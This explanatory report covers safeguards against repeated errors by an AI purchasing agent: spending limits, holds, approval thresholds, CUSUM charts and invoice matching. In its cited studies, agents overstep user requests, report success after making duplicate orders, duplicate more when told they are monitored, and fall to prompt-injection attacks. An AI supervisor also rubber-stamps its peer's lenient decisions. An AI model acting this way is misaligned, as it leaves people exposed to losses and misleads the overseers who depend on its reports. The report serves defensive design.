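Many suppliers may not accept keys, especially those that take orders by email or through an old web form. The company can instead put its own purchase order number on every order and ask the supplier to reject any number it has already received. This works like a key if the supplier's system enforces it, but is much less reliable if a clerk has to notice the repeated number.

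Otherwise, the software should wait for the supplier's maximum delay plus the lag in the supplier's order list, then check that list for the purchase order number before resending the order. If the supplier gives no maximum delay, a person should ask the supplier to confirm that it has no such order and won't process one later.

Giving an agent an order list to check can increase duplicates if the agent relies on it too heavily. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated 28% of actions when they could check an up-to-date list and 31% when the list lagged. Without a list, they duplicated only 13% and asked the human operator in 87% of cases. Telling the agent that its requests will be checked can have a similar effect. When a safety program told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify any repeated request, Sol asked for human help in 3% of cases with a delayed request, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose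 from 50% to 71%.

The company can usually wait for the supplier to confirm whether it received the storeroom order. If the company has eight boxes left, uses one a day and waits a week for delivery, it has one day to find out before it risks running out. If the supplier still hasn't replied by then, ordering again may be sensible, because the staff would use up a duplicate order of twelve boxes in twelve days. Ordering again would be a bad risk with fresh food, which could spoil, or a $2,000 laptop.

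Without keys or an enforced purchase order number, neither the agent nor the company's software can stop the network from delivering the same order request twice. The company can only find the extra order afterwards and try to return it, with a cap on total spending to limit the loss if that fails.

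## Limiting what the agent can spend and how fast

The simplest spending limit is a cap on each order. Suppose the restocking company sets one at $500. If the agent buys cases of gloves instead of boxes, a $150 order becomes a $1,500 one and the cap blocks it. But the cap doesn't stop the 140 orders a week that the agent places from one supplier's old price list, because each is only $150. Together they come to $21,000 a week. A cap low enough to stop them would also block a large share of the company's correct orders.

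A cumulative limit caps the total across many orders. It can stop a run of small mistakes if they push some total above its usual level.

### Five limits on totals

The values below are for the restocking company. They assume that suppliers charge for goods when they ship them, three days after the order.

| Limit | Usual level | Value | Fault it stops | Correct orders it may block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
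| Total spending | $30,000 a day | $40,000 in any 24 hours | The agent places every order twice | A busy December |
| Number of orders | 8 an hour | 20 an hour | Software sends the same order in a loop | A batch sent every morning |
| Quantity of one product | 7 boxes of gloves a week | 30 boxes in any 7 days | The agent ignores undelivered boxes | Extra gloves during a flu outbreak |
| Spending with one supplier | $4,500 in 36 hours | $9,000 in any 36 hours | A wrong price draws every order to one supplier | Extra orders when another supplier runs out |
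| Money committed but not yet charged | $90,000 | $120,000 at any time | The agent repeats back orders | Early orders before a holiday |

The supplier limit is based on the largest loss the company can accept from any one fault, which is $9,000. With a daily review and half a day to react, a fault can run for 36 hours. If the agent can spend no more than $9,000 with a supplier in any 36 hours, a fault confined to that supplier can't lose the company more than that. The limit has to cover a rolling 36-hour period, because one that resets at midnight would let the agent spend the full amount at 23:50 and again at 00:10.

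If an old price makes one supplier look cheapest for everything, the agent could send it $45,000 of orders in 36 hours, and the limit cuts this to $9,000. But if the supplier still gets its usual tenth of the orders, spending stays at $4,500 and the limit has no effect. A limit on total spending also has no effect when a broken feed makes every order wrong without changing the number or size of orders. Setting that limit low enough to hold the loss to $9,000 in 36 hours would also block four out of five orders on a normal day. Cumulative limits therefore can't replace the checks on data and instructions.

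The hourly limit is for fast faults. A loop that sent one order a second would place 3,600 orders in an hour, worth $540,000, but the limit would stop it after 20, worth $3,000. If orders arrive independently around the clock, normal ordering would exceed this limit by chance in only one or two hours a year. An agent that places every order twice sends about 17 an hour, too few to reach the hourly limit. It would reach the limit on total spending after eight hours, when the duplicates are worth $10,000.

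The quantity limit works well against the misread glove instruction. An agent that ignores undelivered boxes orders 12 on the first day, 13 on the second and 14 on the third. The software blocks the third order, after the agent has bought 25 boxes. If the gloves are out of stock and the supplier accepts back orders, the limit cuts the month's total from 564 boxes to 105, even if nobody responds to the blocked orders.

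The company's bank statement is a poor basis for any of these totals because it omits orders that haven't shipped, which come to about $90,000 at any time. Back-ordered gloves might not produce a charge all month. The software should count an order as soon as it is sent, and remove it only when the supplier confirms the rejection or cancellation. The count will still miss duplicates that the network creates after the order is sent, which appear only in the suppliers' records.

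### A seasonal peak

In December the company's orders rise by half, to 300 a day worth $45,000 in total. The $40,000 limit then holds up about 33 correct orders a day. Which orders are held depends on when the agent places them, so an afternoon order for gloves may be held even though a morning order for printer paper went through.

The manager can raise the limit to $60,000 for December, with an end date so that nobody has to remember to lower it. She should do this through an account that the agent can't use. Limits that adjust automatically to recent spending avoid this work, but they can also rise when a fault increases spending. If the limit is always a third above the previous month's average, spending could grow by 30% a month without reaching it, and would be almost five times as high after six months.

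Whatever the limit, the software should treat a held order as still open, so that the agent doesn't reorder the same goods the next morning.

### Where to enforce a limit

Telling the agent to spend no more than $40,000 a day is an instruction, and the agent may fail to follow it. The model would have to keep an accurate total, and an agent that forgets its earlier orders would also leave them out of the total. The ordering software should keep the count and check each order before it leaves:

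1. Add the value of the proposed order to each running total.
2. Hold the order if any total would exceed its limit.
3. Otherwise, reserve the amount and send the order.

The software has to check each order against the daily limit and reserve the amount in a single step. Suppose the day's total is $39,800 and ten $150 orders arrive at the same moment. If the software checks all ten before reserving any money, it calculates a new total of $39,950 for each one and approves them all, which brings the total to $41,300.

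The ordering software also has to be the agent's only way to buy. If the agent has a web browser and a saved card, it can place orders that the software never counts. The company can keep supplier passwords and card details in the ordering software without giving the agent access to them.

### Testing whether the limit works

A limit can appear in the settings and still fail to stop anything, as Knight Capital's $2 million account limit did. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report a similar defect in their own software, which has AI agents attempt tasks repeatedly. All 69 tasks in their catalogue had a time limit, which the software displayed and recorded correctly but checked only before each attempt. One task with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds in a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

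The defect concerned time, but spending limits can fail in the same way. If the ordering software checks the total only before each batch, a batch of 200 orders can take the total from $39,000 to $69,000 before it checks again.

Fixing the defect exposed a second one, a time limit too short for real agents. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration program used in testing needed only about 0.4 seconds. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds over 31 measured attempts, and almost every task would have stopped during its first attempt. The restocking company can avoid a similar problem by checking which of last year's correct orders, including December's, the new limits would have blocked.

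Bhardwaj and colleagues propose checking, for every limit, which test fails when its enforcement is removed. If no test fails, the limit is only a label. The restocking company could set a test limit of $100 and submit two $60 orders to a dummy supplier. The software should send the first and hold the second. The company then switches off the check and reruns the test. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the limit.

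### Evidence from RATION

Some experimental evidence suggests that limits on totals add protection that limits on single actions lack. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. An AI model first reads the user's request and extracts any explicit limits, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Ordinary software then blocks any action that would break one.

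RATION also sets behavioural thresholds for the number of actions, the number that change data or involve third parties, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks. When an agent exceeds one, RATION holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. After five interventions the threshold is about 7.6 times its original value (1.5^5), so an hourly limit of 20 orders would become 152.

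This may work for an agent that has strayed from its task. But an agent that has the wrong price has no reason to change its decision when asked to reconsider, so rising thresholds are unsuitable as spending limits. RATION's explicit limits don't rise, and they keep blocking actions however often the agent tries.

Most of the tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in two sets of simulated tasks as Du and colleagues added each kind of rule.

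| Rules in force | AgentDyn | DTap, telecoms tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Explicit limits on totals added | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Behavioural thresholds added | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Adding limits on totals more than halved the successful attacks in AgentDyn but made much less difference in the telecoms tasks. The limits didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed in either set. The behavioural thresholds may have reduced it in AgentDyn, where completion fell from 70% to 63% when they were added, although the margin of error was wide.

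A smaller test is more relevant to a stale price feed, which involves no attacker. Du and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 agents 12 web tasks in which a page was missing and 18 in which a site refused requests because it had received too many. Without RATION, the agents overstepped the user's request in 83% of the missing-page tasks and 11% of the refused-request tasks, mostly by searching in places the user hadn't asked about. With RATION, they never overstepped, and they still completed every task when there was no error. The agents didn't buy anything in this test, and 30 tasks are too few to give a reliable error rate.

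A company that wanted to use this design for purchasing would have to change it in two ways. First, it would have to carry totals over between tasks. RATION counts them within one task, so the totals would reset to zero every morning if the agent started a new task each day. Second, the software should hold every order if the model fails twice to turn the user's request into valid limits, whereas RATION continues without the explicit limits. Having the manager enter the limits herself would be safer still.

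### Singapore's framework for financial agents

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published a broader framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before execution, and which records the firm keeps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) says these checks exist because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene.

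Tarry Singh's personal blog post *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (2026) lists the main components as a policy engine, a runtime validator and an append-only audit ledger. In the restocking company, these would be the stored limit of 30 boxes, the software that checks each order against it, and a record of the result that nobody can later change.

SAFR is for payments, treasury, wealth management and client services, and its pilots had not yet started when it was published, according to MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026). Baker McKenzie says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A restocking company can borrow the design, but doing so would not show that the company had met a legal standard.

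### Signed payment mandates

A signed payment mandate is meant to show a supplier or a bank what the agent had permission to buy, which the company's own limits don't show. It is a digital record of the buyer's authorisation, signed so that other companies can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.

Luitel (2026) gives an invented example of the problem in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, which Fortune republished in August. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted a general permission that the user gave weeks earlier.

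Luitel argues that a full solution would link the user's account, the agent and the task, set limits for that task, and carry a shared reference through every company's records. The retailer would also check the limits at checkout, and each company would keep records that reveal any later changes to them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides some of this. Its records can show the limits the user approved and the information each company received. But AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how to retrieve it.

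The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records in real time. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the final outcome.

A genuine mandate also doesn't make an order correct. Sfiris notes that a buyer can authorise a spending limit while the basket is invalid, for example because the price or stock has changed. Under AP2, the merchant still has to decide whether the mandate can apply to the current order. Card networks and other payment providers handle credentials, fraud risk and the payment itself, but they don't establish that the product is right. An order for twelve boxes in the wrong size could pass all of these checks.

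The most important detail for limiting a systematic error is whether a mandate caps each purchase or the total of all purchases. Luitel does not specify which applies in AP2, so a company should test it with its own provider. For example, it could authorise $200 and attempt two purchases of $120. If both go through, the mandate works like a cap on each order.

Even a mandate that tracks total spending can include only the purchases made under it. Ten suppliers with a $9,000 mandate each could receive a total of $90,000, and orders on account might not use a mandate at all, so the restocking company still needs its own running total of all its purchases.

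### Approval above a threshold

The company can also require a person to approve orders above a set dollar threshold. A lower threshold means more approval requests. The table assumes that a quarter of orders are above $200, 3% are above $500, and each approval takes a minute.

| Approval required | Requests a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Above $200 | 50 | 50 minutes |
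| Above $500 | 6 | 6 minutes |

Requiring approval for orders above $500 would give someone a chance to catch the $1,500 orders for cases of gloves. It would miss all 140 of the $150 orders from the old price list, as the $500 cap did. An agent could also avoid approval by splitting one large order into several smaller ones, so the software should add up orders for the same product before it applies the threshold.

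Asking for approval when an order would exceed a cumulative limit makes better use of the reviewer's time. The reviewer would then be deciding on the third glove order in three days, and the screen could show the two before it.

None of this helps if the reviewer approves everything by habit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), addresses this in how it classifies agents. If the records show that people accept an agent's proposals by reflex, the draft would class it as one that works alone and asks for help only when it is uncertain, even if its settings require approval. The draft cites research on automation, including partly automated driving, which found that people who monitor a capable system become worse at stepping in. It does not measure reviewers, so it can't show how often they would miss a bad purchase order.

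Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret when there are few requests. If 1% of orders are wrong, a careful reviewer with six requests a day has a 16% chance of finding nothing to reject in 30 days. With 50 requests a day, the chance is almost zero, so a month without a rejection would be a strong sign that the reviewer is approving orders out of habit.

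The draft also suggests a more direct test, in which the company occasionally plants a wrong order among the real ones and the software intercepts it if the reviewer approves it. One planted order a day would take the reviewer an extra minute. If she catches 30 out of 30, the company can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 10% of similar mistakes. The planted orders should resemble likely mistakes, such as an old price or a duplicate, because an obvious error, such as a request for 10,000 boxes of gloves, would test very little.

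### A delay before the order leaves

The software can hold each order for a fixed time and then send it unless someone objects, rather than wait for approval. This resembles a supplier's cancellation period, but the company controls it and can use it with suppliers that refuse cancellations. The manager also sees the waiting orders together, so three glove orders in a row are easier to notice than in three separate approval requests.

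If the reviewer checks orders once a day, a 24-hour hold would give her a chance to see every order before it is sent. If she needs another 12 hours to react, the hold has to last 36 hours. A four-hour hold protects the company only against faults that a person or monitoring software finds in that time. The hold also has to allow for the night, because a four-hour hold would release an order placed at 1 a.m. at 5 a.m., before anyone had seen it.

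Holding orders slows delivery. To avoid running out during a 24-hour hold, the company needs an extra day's stock of every product. This is one box of gloves, but about $30,000 of goods across all products. A four-hour hold would need about $5,000 of extra stock.

An order's price and stock data can also go out of date while the order is on hold. If a glove order is held for an extra 24 hours, the chance that its price is still correct when the supplier acts falls from 95% to 86%. The software should therefore make its final check of price and stock when the hold ends.

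The company could send orders for familiar products from familiar suppliers after an hour, and keep the 24-hour hold for new products and for orders that would bring a total close to its limit. It could send urgent orders immediately, up to perhaps $1,000 a day, as long as the software still counts them towards the other limits.

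## Detecting an error that repeats across orders

Spending limits and holds don't find a fault by themselves, so the restocking company also needs a way to detect wrong orders that look normal in size, price and number.

### Why every order can pass its own check

Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A check on each order would probably have found a known supplier, a plausible product and a delivery fee of about $10. The mistake was placing ten orders where one or two would have done, which can be seen only by looking at the orders together.

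The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose the old price list shows a supplier's gloves at $11.25 a box, but that supplier now charges $12.50 and another approved supplier charges $11.50. The agent orders twelve boxes from the first supplier because it looks cheapest. The order passes a check because the price matches the list, the total is far below the $500 cap and the supplier is approved. All 20 such orders a day pass because the check relies on the same outdated list.

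de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give a more general version of this problem for banks. In their simulation, 200 lending programs assess two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, but one group has sparser credit records, so the programs' estimates for it are less certain. Each program treats any two applicants with the same estimated risk alike, and so always passes its own fairness check. The programs also react to a shared record of losses by becoming warier of uncertain estimates. The gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no program ever fails its check.

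The simulation shows that a company's orders can be wrong as a whole even when each one passes. It was built to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often real banks have the problem.

### Signals that appear only across orders

The table lists six signals and the earliest time each would be noticeable at the restocking company. The times assume 200 orders a day and three-day delivery.

| Signal | Possible fault | Earliest clear sign |
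|---|---|---|
| Average price per unit rises | The agent reads an old price list | Same day if the supplier confirms its prices, otherwise about 3 days |
| One supplier's share grows | A wrong price makes that supplier look cheapest | 36 minutes if it gets every order, a day if its share doubles |
| Identical quantities recur | Software or the agent repeats an order | The second or third order |
| Prices stop moving | The feed has frozen | About a day |
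| Returns rise | The agent buys the wrong size or material | 5 days or more |
| Stock is low and nothing is on order | The agent has failed to reorder | The next stock count |

The first signal shows why averages help. If prices normally vary by about 5% from one order to the next, an 11% increase on one order proves little. But the average of 20 orders normally varies by only about 1.1% (5% ÷ √20), so an 11% increase in that average is almost certainly real. The company has to calculate the average from the prices that suppliers confirm or charge, because the agent's own records still show $11.25.

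If orders are independent, a supplier that normally gets a tenth of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1^5) of getting five in a row. At 200 orders a day, five orders take 36 minutes. If the supplier's share only doubles, it gets about 40 orders in a day instead of 20, well outside the usual range of about 12 to 28. A promotion could have the same effect, so the change is worth checking but doesn't prove a fault.

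Comparing identical order quantities with usage helps show whether they are a mistake. If a storeroom uses one box of gloves a day, an order for seven boxes every Monday is normal, but two orders for twelve boxes on the same day are suspicious. Counting how many prices change across the whole list is a useful backup to the feed's heartbeat for detecting frozen prices.

Returns are the slowest signal because the goods have to arrive first. Suppose a company normally returns four orders a day, and a fault adds four more a day for gloves in the wrong size. Delivery takes three days, and the increase takes about two more to stand out, by which point the company has returned 16 orders instead of eight. If the gloves sit unopened on a shelf, noticing the fault could take weeks.

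### The cumulative sum chart

Watching several signals by eye is tiring, and it is hard to tell when a run of bad orders is too long to be chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart gives a rule for deciding. It keeps a running total that rises with each wrong order and falls slightly with each right one, and it triggers an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

To set it up, the company chooses the usual error rate, *p*₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, *p*₁. With *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 5%, the changes are:

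- wrong order: ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln(5) = +1.609
- right order: ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) = ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041

These numbers measure the evidence that the error rate is 5% rather than 1%. A wrong order is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, while a correct order is slightly less likely. Adding the logarithms of these ratios combines the evidence from all the orders. The software sets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and sounds the alarm when it reaches *h* = 7.

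The next table follows one run of 30 orders.

| Orders | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 10 right | −0.41 | 1.20 |
| 1 wrong | +1.61 | 2.81 |
| 5 right | −0.21 | 2.60 |
| 1 wrong | +1.61 | 4.21 |
| 8 right | −0.33 | 3.88 |
| 1 wrong | +1.61 | 5.49 |
| 2 right | −0.08 | 5.41 |
| 1 wrong | +1.61 | 7.02 (alarm) |

About 39 right orders cancel one wrong one, so isolated mistakes don't accumulate. Starting from zero, five wrong orders set off the alarm if no more than 25 right ones come between the first and the last.

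The floor at zero keeps a good record from delaying the detection of a new fault. Without the floor, the sum would fall by an average of 0.025 per order at the usual error rate, or about 35 over a normal week. If a fault then affected 10% of orders, the sum would take about 250 orders just to return to zero.

### How quickly the chart finds a fault

Suppose a fault makes 10% of orders wrong on top of the usual 1%, so that the total error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%. The average change per order is then:

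0.109 × 1.609 − 0.891 × 0.041 = 0.139

Dividing the threshold by this gives 7 ÷ 0.139, or about 50 orders, which take 6 hours. This estimate ignores the floor and assumes the sum lands exactly on 7, though it usually jumps past it. A calculation that follows every possible path of the sum gives an average of about 53 orders, or 6.4 hours.

The shortcut overestimates the delay for small faults. If a fault affects 2% of orders, the total error rate is 2.98% and the sum rises by an average of only 0.0079 per order. Dividing 7 by 0.0079 gives about 880 orders, or 4.4 days. The full calculation gives about 500 orders, or 2.5 days, because the sum moves up and down by much more than 0.0079 from order to order and the floor limits how far it can fall.

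A manager who reads every order each Monday takes 3.5 days on average, so even 2.5 days is only a day faster, though the software saves her 23 hours of reading. The chart is slow here because its settings make the rises and falls cancel out exactly at a total error rate of 2.5%, and 2.98% is barely above that.

All these figures assume that the sum starts at zero, that orders arrive steadily, that the fault affects orders at random, and, least realistically, that the software knows at once whether each order was right.

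### Separate charts for possible shared causes

The 2% fault produces four wrong orders a day among nearly 200 correct ones. If all four come from one product line, such as gloves from a supplier that has changed its pack size, a chart for that line alone shows a higher error rate because it excludes the correct orders from other lines. The table shows what happens when the software puts the affected orders in groups of different sizes.

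| Orders a day in the chart | Wrong because of the fault | Average orders until alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | about 500 | 2.5 days |
| 80 | 4 | about 120 | 1.5 days |
| 20 | 4 | about 25 | 1.25 days |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 days |

The grouping doesn't have to be perfect. A chart of 20 orders a day, four of them wrong, works about as well as a chart of only those four, because both charts raise an alarm after about five wrong orders and the wrong orders arrive at the same rate.

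Charts of very small groups are less useful. With 300 products, each one gets fewer than five orders a week, so five wrong orders for a single product would take more than a week to accumulate. If the same fault affects several products, a chart for their shared supplier or price list will show it sooner.

### Order provenance

To group orders by cause, the company has to know what produced each one. Order provenance is the record of which data, instruction and model versions produced an order. For a glove order, it might look like this:

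| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Price | $11.25, from price file 212, which the supplier last confirmed eight days ago |
| Stock | 8 boxes, counted at 07:40 |
| Already on order | 0 boxes |
| Instruction | Glove fields, version 14 |
| Model | Name, version and settings |
| Ordering software | Release 3.2 |
| Supplier and unit | Approved supplier 6, box of 100 |

The ordering software should write this record before it sends the order, because nobody can rely on the agent to reconstruct it later. The investor whose agent put 72 eggs in his shopping basket found this out. At 200 orders a day, the company would collect 73,000 short records a year, which would cost almost nothing to store.

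de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose something similar for whole groups of agents. Their minimum set of controls includes a register of each agent's version and purpose, and a map of the models, data and tools that agents share. If two restocking agents read the same price file, their orders belong in the same chart for that file.

When an alarm sounds, the company can use its records to help find the cause. Suppose all five wrong orders used price file 212, which supplies prices for a tenth of the company's orders. If the file had nothing to do with the errors, the chance that all five would use it is 1 in 100,000. Someone who checks 40 possible causes is more likely to find such a match by chance, but the probability is still at most about 1 in 2,500.

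Some possible causes always occur together. If only one supplier uses file 212, the records can't show whether the file or the supplier caused the error. Comparing orders from before and after the file last changed may show which did. The company should start a new chart whenever the model, instruction or software changes, so that correct orders from the old version don't make the new version's errors harder to detect.

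### False alarms

A chart will sometimes sound an alarm when nothing has changed. The method guarantees an average of at least e^7, or about 1,100, orders between these false alarms on each chart. For the restocking company, that minimum is five or six days. With these settings and a usual error rate of 1%, the actual average is about 75,000 orders, or roughly a year.

False alarms are likely to be more frequent in practice, for two reasons. First, each order goes into several charts, for example one each for its supplier, price source, instruction and model version. At 200 orders a day, the four sets of charts receive 800 entries a day, which reduces the average time between false alarms to about 94 days. Second, the usual error rate may be higher than the company thinks. If it is really 2%, each chart sounds an alarm about every 2,050 entries, and the company gets one every two or three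 days, so often that staff would soon stop checking them.

The company can raise the threshold. With *h* = 9, false alarms are about seven times as far apart, and the chart takes six orders instead of five to signal when every order is wrong.

A company can also change the error rate that a chart looks for. With this rate, *p*₁, set to 50%, a group chart would sound an alarm after only two wrong orders in a row. But false alarms would come roughly every 4,700 entries, even at a usual error rate of 1%. This setting might suit expensive goods, for which checking a false alarm for a few minutes costs much less than a third wrong order.

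### When the company learns that an order was wrong

The chart depends on knowing whether each order was right, and often nobody knows yet. A supplier's confirmation can reveal a wrong price within minutes, but a wrong size may go unnoticed until someone opens the box. The next table compares the average delay and exposure when the company learns whether an order was right immediately and when it learns this after a three-day delivery.

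| Fault and chart | Learns at once | Learns after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders, one chart for everything | 6 hours, $800 | 3.3 days, $9,800 |
| 2% of orders, one chart for everything | 2.5 days, $1,500 | 5.5 days, $3,300 |
| 2% of orders, chart for the affected line | 1.25 days, $750 | 4.25 days, $2,550 |

Late knowledge wipes out most of the benefit. For the 10% fault, a weekly review that finds every wrong order has an average exposure of $10,500, hardly more than the chart's $9,800. For the 2% fault, the weekly review's $2,100 is lower than either chart's figure. (The comparison flatters the weekly review, since a manager can't see a wrong size before the box arrives either.)

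It therefore makes sense to track each kind of mistake using the earliest evidence available. One set of charts can use suppliers' confirmations to track price errors with almost no delay, and another can track errors that only appear on delivery.

Late results can also distort a chart. Staff may report a wrong delivery within the hour but say nothing about a right one. If the software enters complaints at once but waits a week before counting the other orders as right, the sum rises too quickly and causes false alarms. The simplest solution is to enter every order at a fixed time after its expected delivery, such as one day.

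### Why the checker needs its own data

A chart also depends on the person or system that marks orders as wrong. Suppose the company uses a second AI model to check the agent's prices, and both models read the same frozen feed. The feed shows $11.25, the agent ordered at $11.25, and the second model approves. The chart records every order as correct, and the sum stays near zero while the company overpays. A better model, or one from another developer, would approve the same price if it read the same feed.

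Two checkers that run on the same model can also share its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an example from an experiment in which the company's AI ran small shops in its offices. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, an AI manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from handing out discounts and free goods. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots, as one would expect from agents built on the same model.

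Both agents also supported a plan to agree a price for onions months in advance. The manager cancelled the plan after a member of staff told them about a 1958 US law banning such contracts, which neither agent had taken into account.

For purchases, an independent check needs data that reached the company by another route:

- The supplier's confirmation comes from the supplier's order system, so it can reveal that the price feed has frozen.
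- A delivery count comes from a person in the storeroom, who should ideally count the boxes before seeing how many the agent ordered.
- A price that someone looks up by telephone or on the supplier's own site doesn't pass through the company's cache.
- A bank statement shows charges that may be missing from the agent's records.

The agent's own summary isn't an independent check on its work, and agents often report success after creating a duplicate order. Two files from a supplier may not be independent of each other either, if the supplier produces both from the same database. If that database is wrong, only the delivery, the invoice or another supplier's price can reveal the error.

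### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Accounts departments have long combined such records through three-way matching. The company compares what it ordered, what arrived and what the supplier charged, and pays the invoice only if they agree. An order based on the old price list shows twelve boxes at $11.25. Storeroom staff count twelve boxes, but the invoice lists twelve at $12.50. The match fails because the totals differ by $15.

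The method is much weaker against an agent that makes the wrong decision, as the table shows.

| Fault | Order | Delivery | Invoice | Does matching find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 12 boxes at $11.25 | 12 boxes | 12 boxes at $12.50 | Yes |
| Network delivers the request twice | 12 boxes | 24 boxes | 24 boxes | Yes |
| Agent buys cases instead of boxes | 12 cases | 12 cases | 12 cases | No |
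| Agent ignores boxes on the way | 13 boxes | 13 boxes | 13 boxes | No |
| Agent places the order again under a new number | Two orders of 12 | Two deliveries of 12 | Two invoices for 12 | No |

In the last three cases, the supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The company needs a fourth record, the quantity it required, which its software can already calculate from the instruction's fields. Comparing the order with that quantity reveals all three faults before delivery.

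If the company allows small price differences, it should keep track of them. A rule that ignores anything under $20 would pass the $15 overcharge every time. At 20 orders a day, that comes to $2,100 a week. The software can pay these invoices without delay, but it should still count them as wrong in the price chart.

### Small random audits

Some mistakes pass every automatic comparison. For example, the stored instruction may name vinyl gloves when the staff need nitrile. The order, delivery, invoice and calculated need then all agree, even though the staff can't use the gloves. To find such mistakes, a person has to look at a few orders in detail and ask whoever uses the goods whether they are the right ones.

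If someone audits five random orders a day, at five minutes each, a fault that affects 10% of orders will turn up after two days on average, and one that affects 2% after ten days. Audits are therefore no faster than a weekly sample at finding small faults, and the charts should catch most of those. The audits are mainly for testing the automatic checks. If a month's 150 audited orders are all correct, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its orders contain errors that the checks miss.

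Audits also help measure the usual error rate, but slowly. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% would take about six months, or 900 audited orders. Matching covers every order and could do this in a week or two, but only for the errors it can detect.

The software, not the agent, should pick which orders the auditor checks. The auditor should also pick a few products at random from the storeroom shelves each week, because a sample of orders can't include one that the agent failed to place.

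### Monitors for the whole pattern of orders

A CUSUM needs someone to define a wrong order in advance. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitors that instead compare the overall pattern of decisions with the expected one. Their main indicator is called *M*₂:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D*(observed, expected) / ln 2

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they have nothing in common, so *M*₂ ranges from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for no overlap.

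Suppose the restocking company expects to divide its orders equally among ten suppliers. If one supplier's share doubles to 20% and the others shrink equally, *M*₂ falls only to 0.986. If that supplier gets every order, *M*₂ falls to 0.24. On an ordinary day with 200 orders, chance alone lowers *M*₂ to about 0.992. An alarm for the doubled share would therefore need a threshold very close to 1, and the company would have to set it using data from its own normal days.

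The paper tests the indicator in a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of which is prohibited. In half of the 200 runs, the agents' behaviour shifts among the permitted actions for 70 steps before moving towards the prohibited one. With the same limit on false alarms, *M*₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions.

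The order of events in the simulation gave *M*₂ an advantage. If the prohibited action had increased first, *M*₂ would have given no early warning. The researchers present the result as an illustration and say that *M*₂ has yet to be shown to beat simpler methods, including cumulative sum tests, on real agents.

*M*₂ also misses any fault that leaves the proportions unchanged. If the agent overpays a supplier that still gets its usual tenth of the orders, a monitor of supplier shares won't detect the error. The company could also monitor price changes, but every new monitor brings more false alarms. For a restocking agent, the CUSUM seems better to start with, because most of the agent's likely errors are easy to define. *M*₂ may be more useful for catching faults nobody has thought of.

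### Whether agents notice their own repeated errors

An agent that could recognize it had made the same mistake five times would save much of this work. There is little direct evidence on whether agents can do this, but experiments with AI-run shops show what agents did when their mistakes had visible consequences.

The largest, *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), is a simulation in which seven AI models ran an online clothes shop for 30 to 45 simulated days. The agents could set prices, ship orders, handle returns and buy stock from 40 suppliers, but could take only a limited number of actions each half-day. Customers kept ordering whether or not the agent was ready.

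In 178 of 693 trials (26%), the agent restocked too little, too late or only its main products. In 60 trials it placed no purchase orders, and 41 of these involved Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of its runs, Gemini let its stock fall from 1,603 items to zero and lost 61 customer orders. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the pattern in one run, writing that its second-tier products were selling out and "I never restocked them", but by then stock was already running out.

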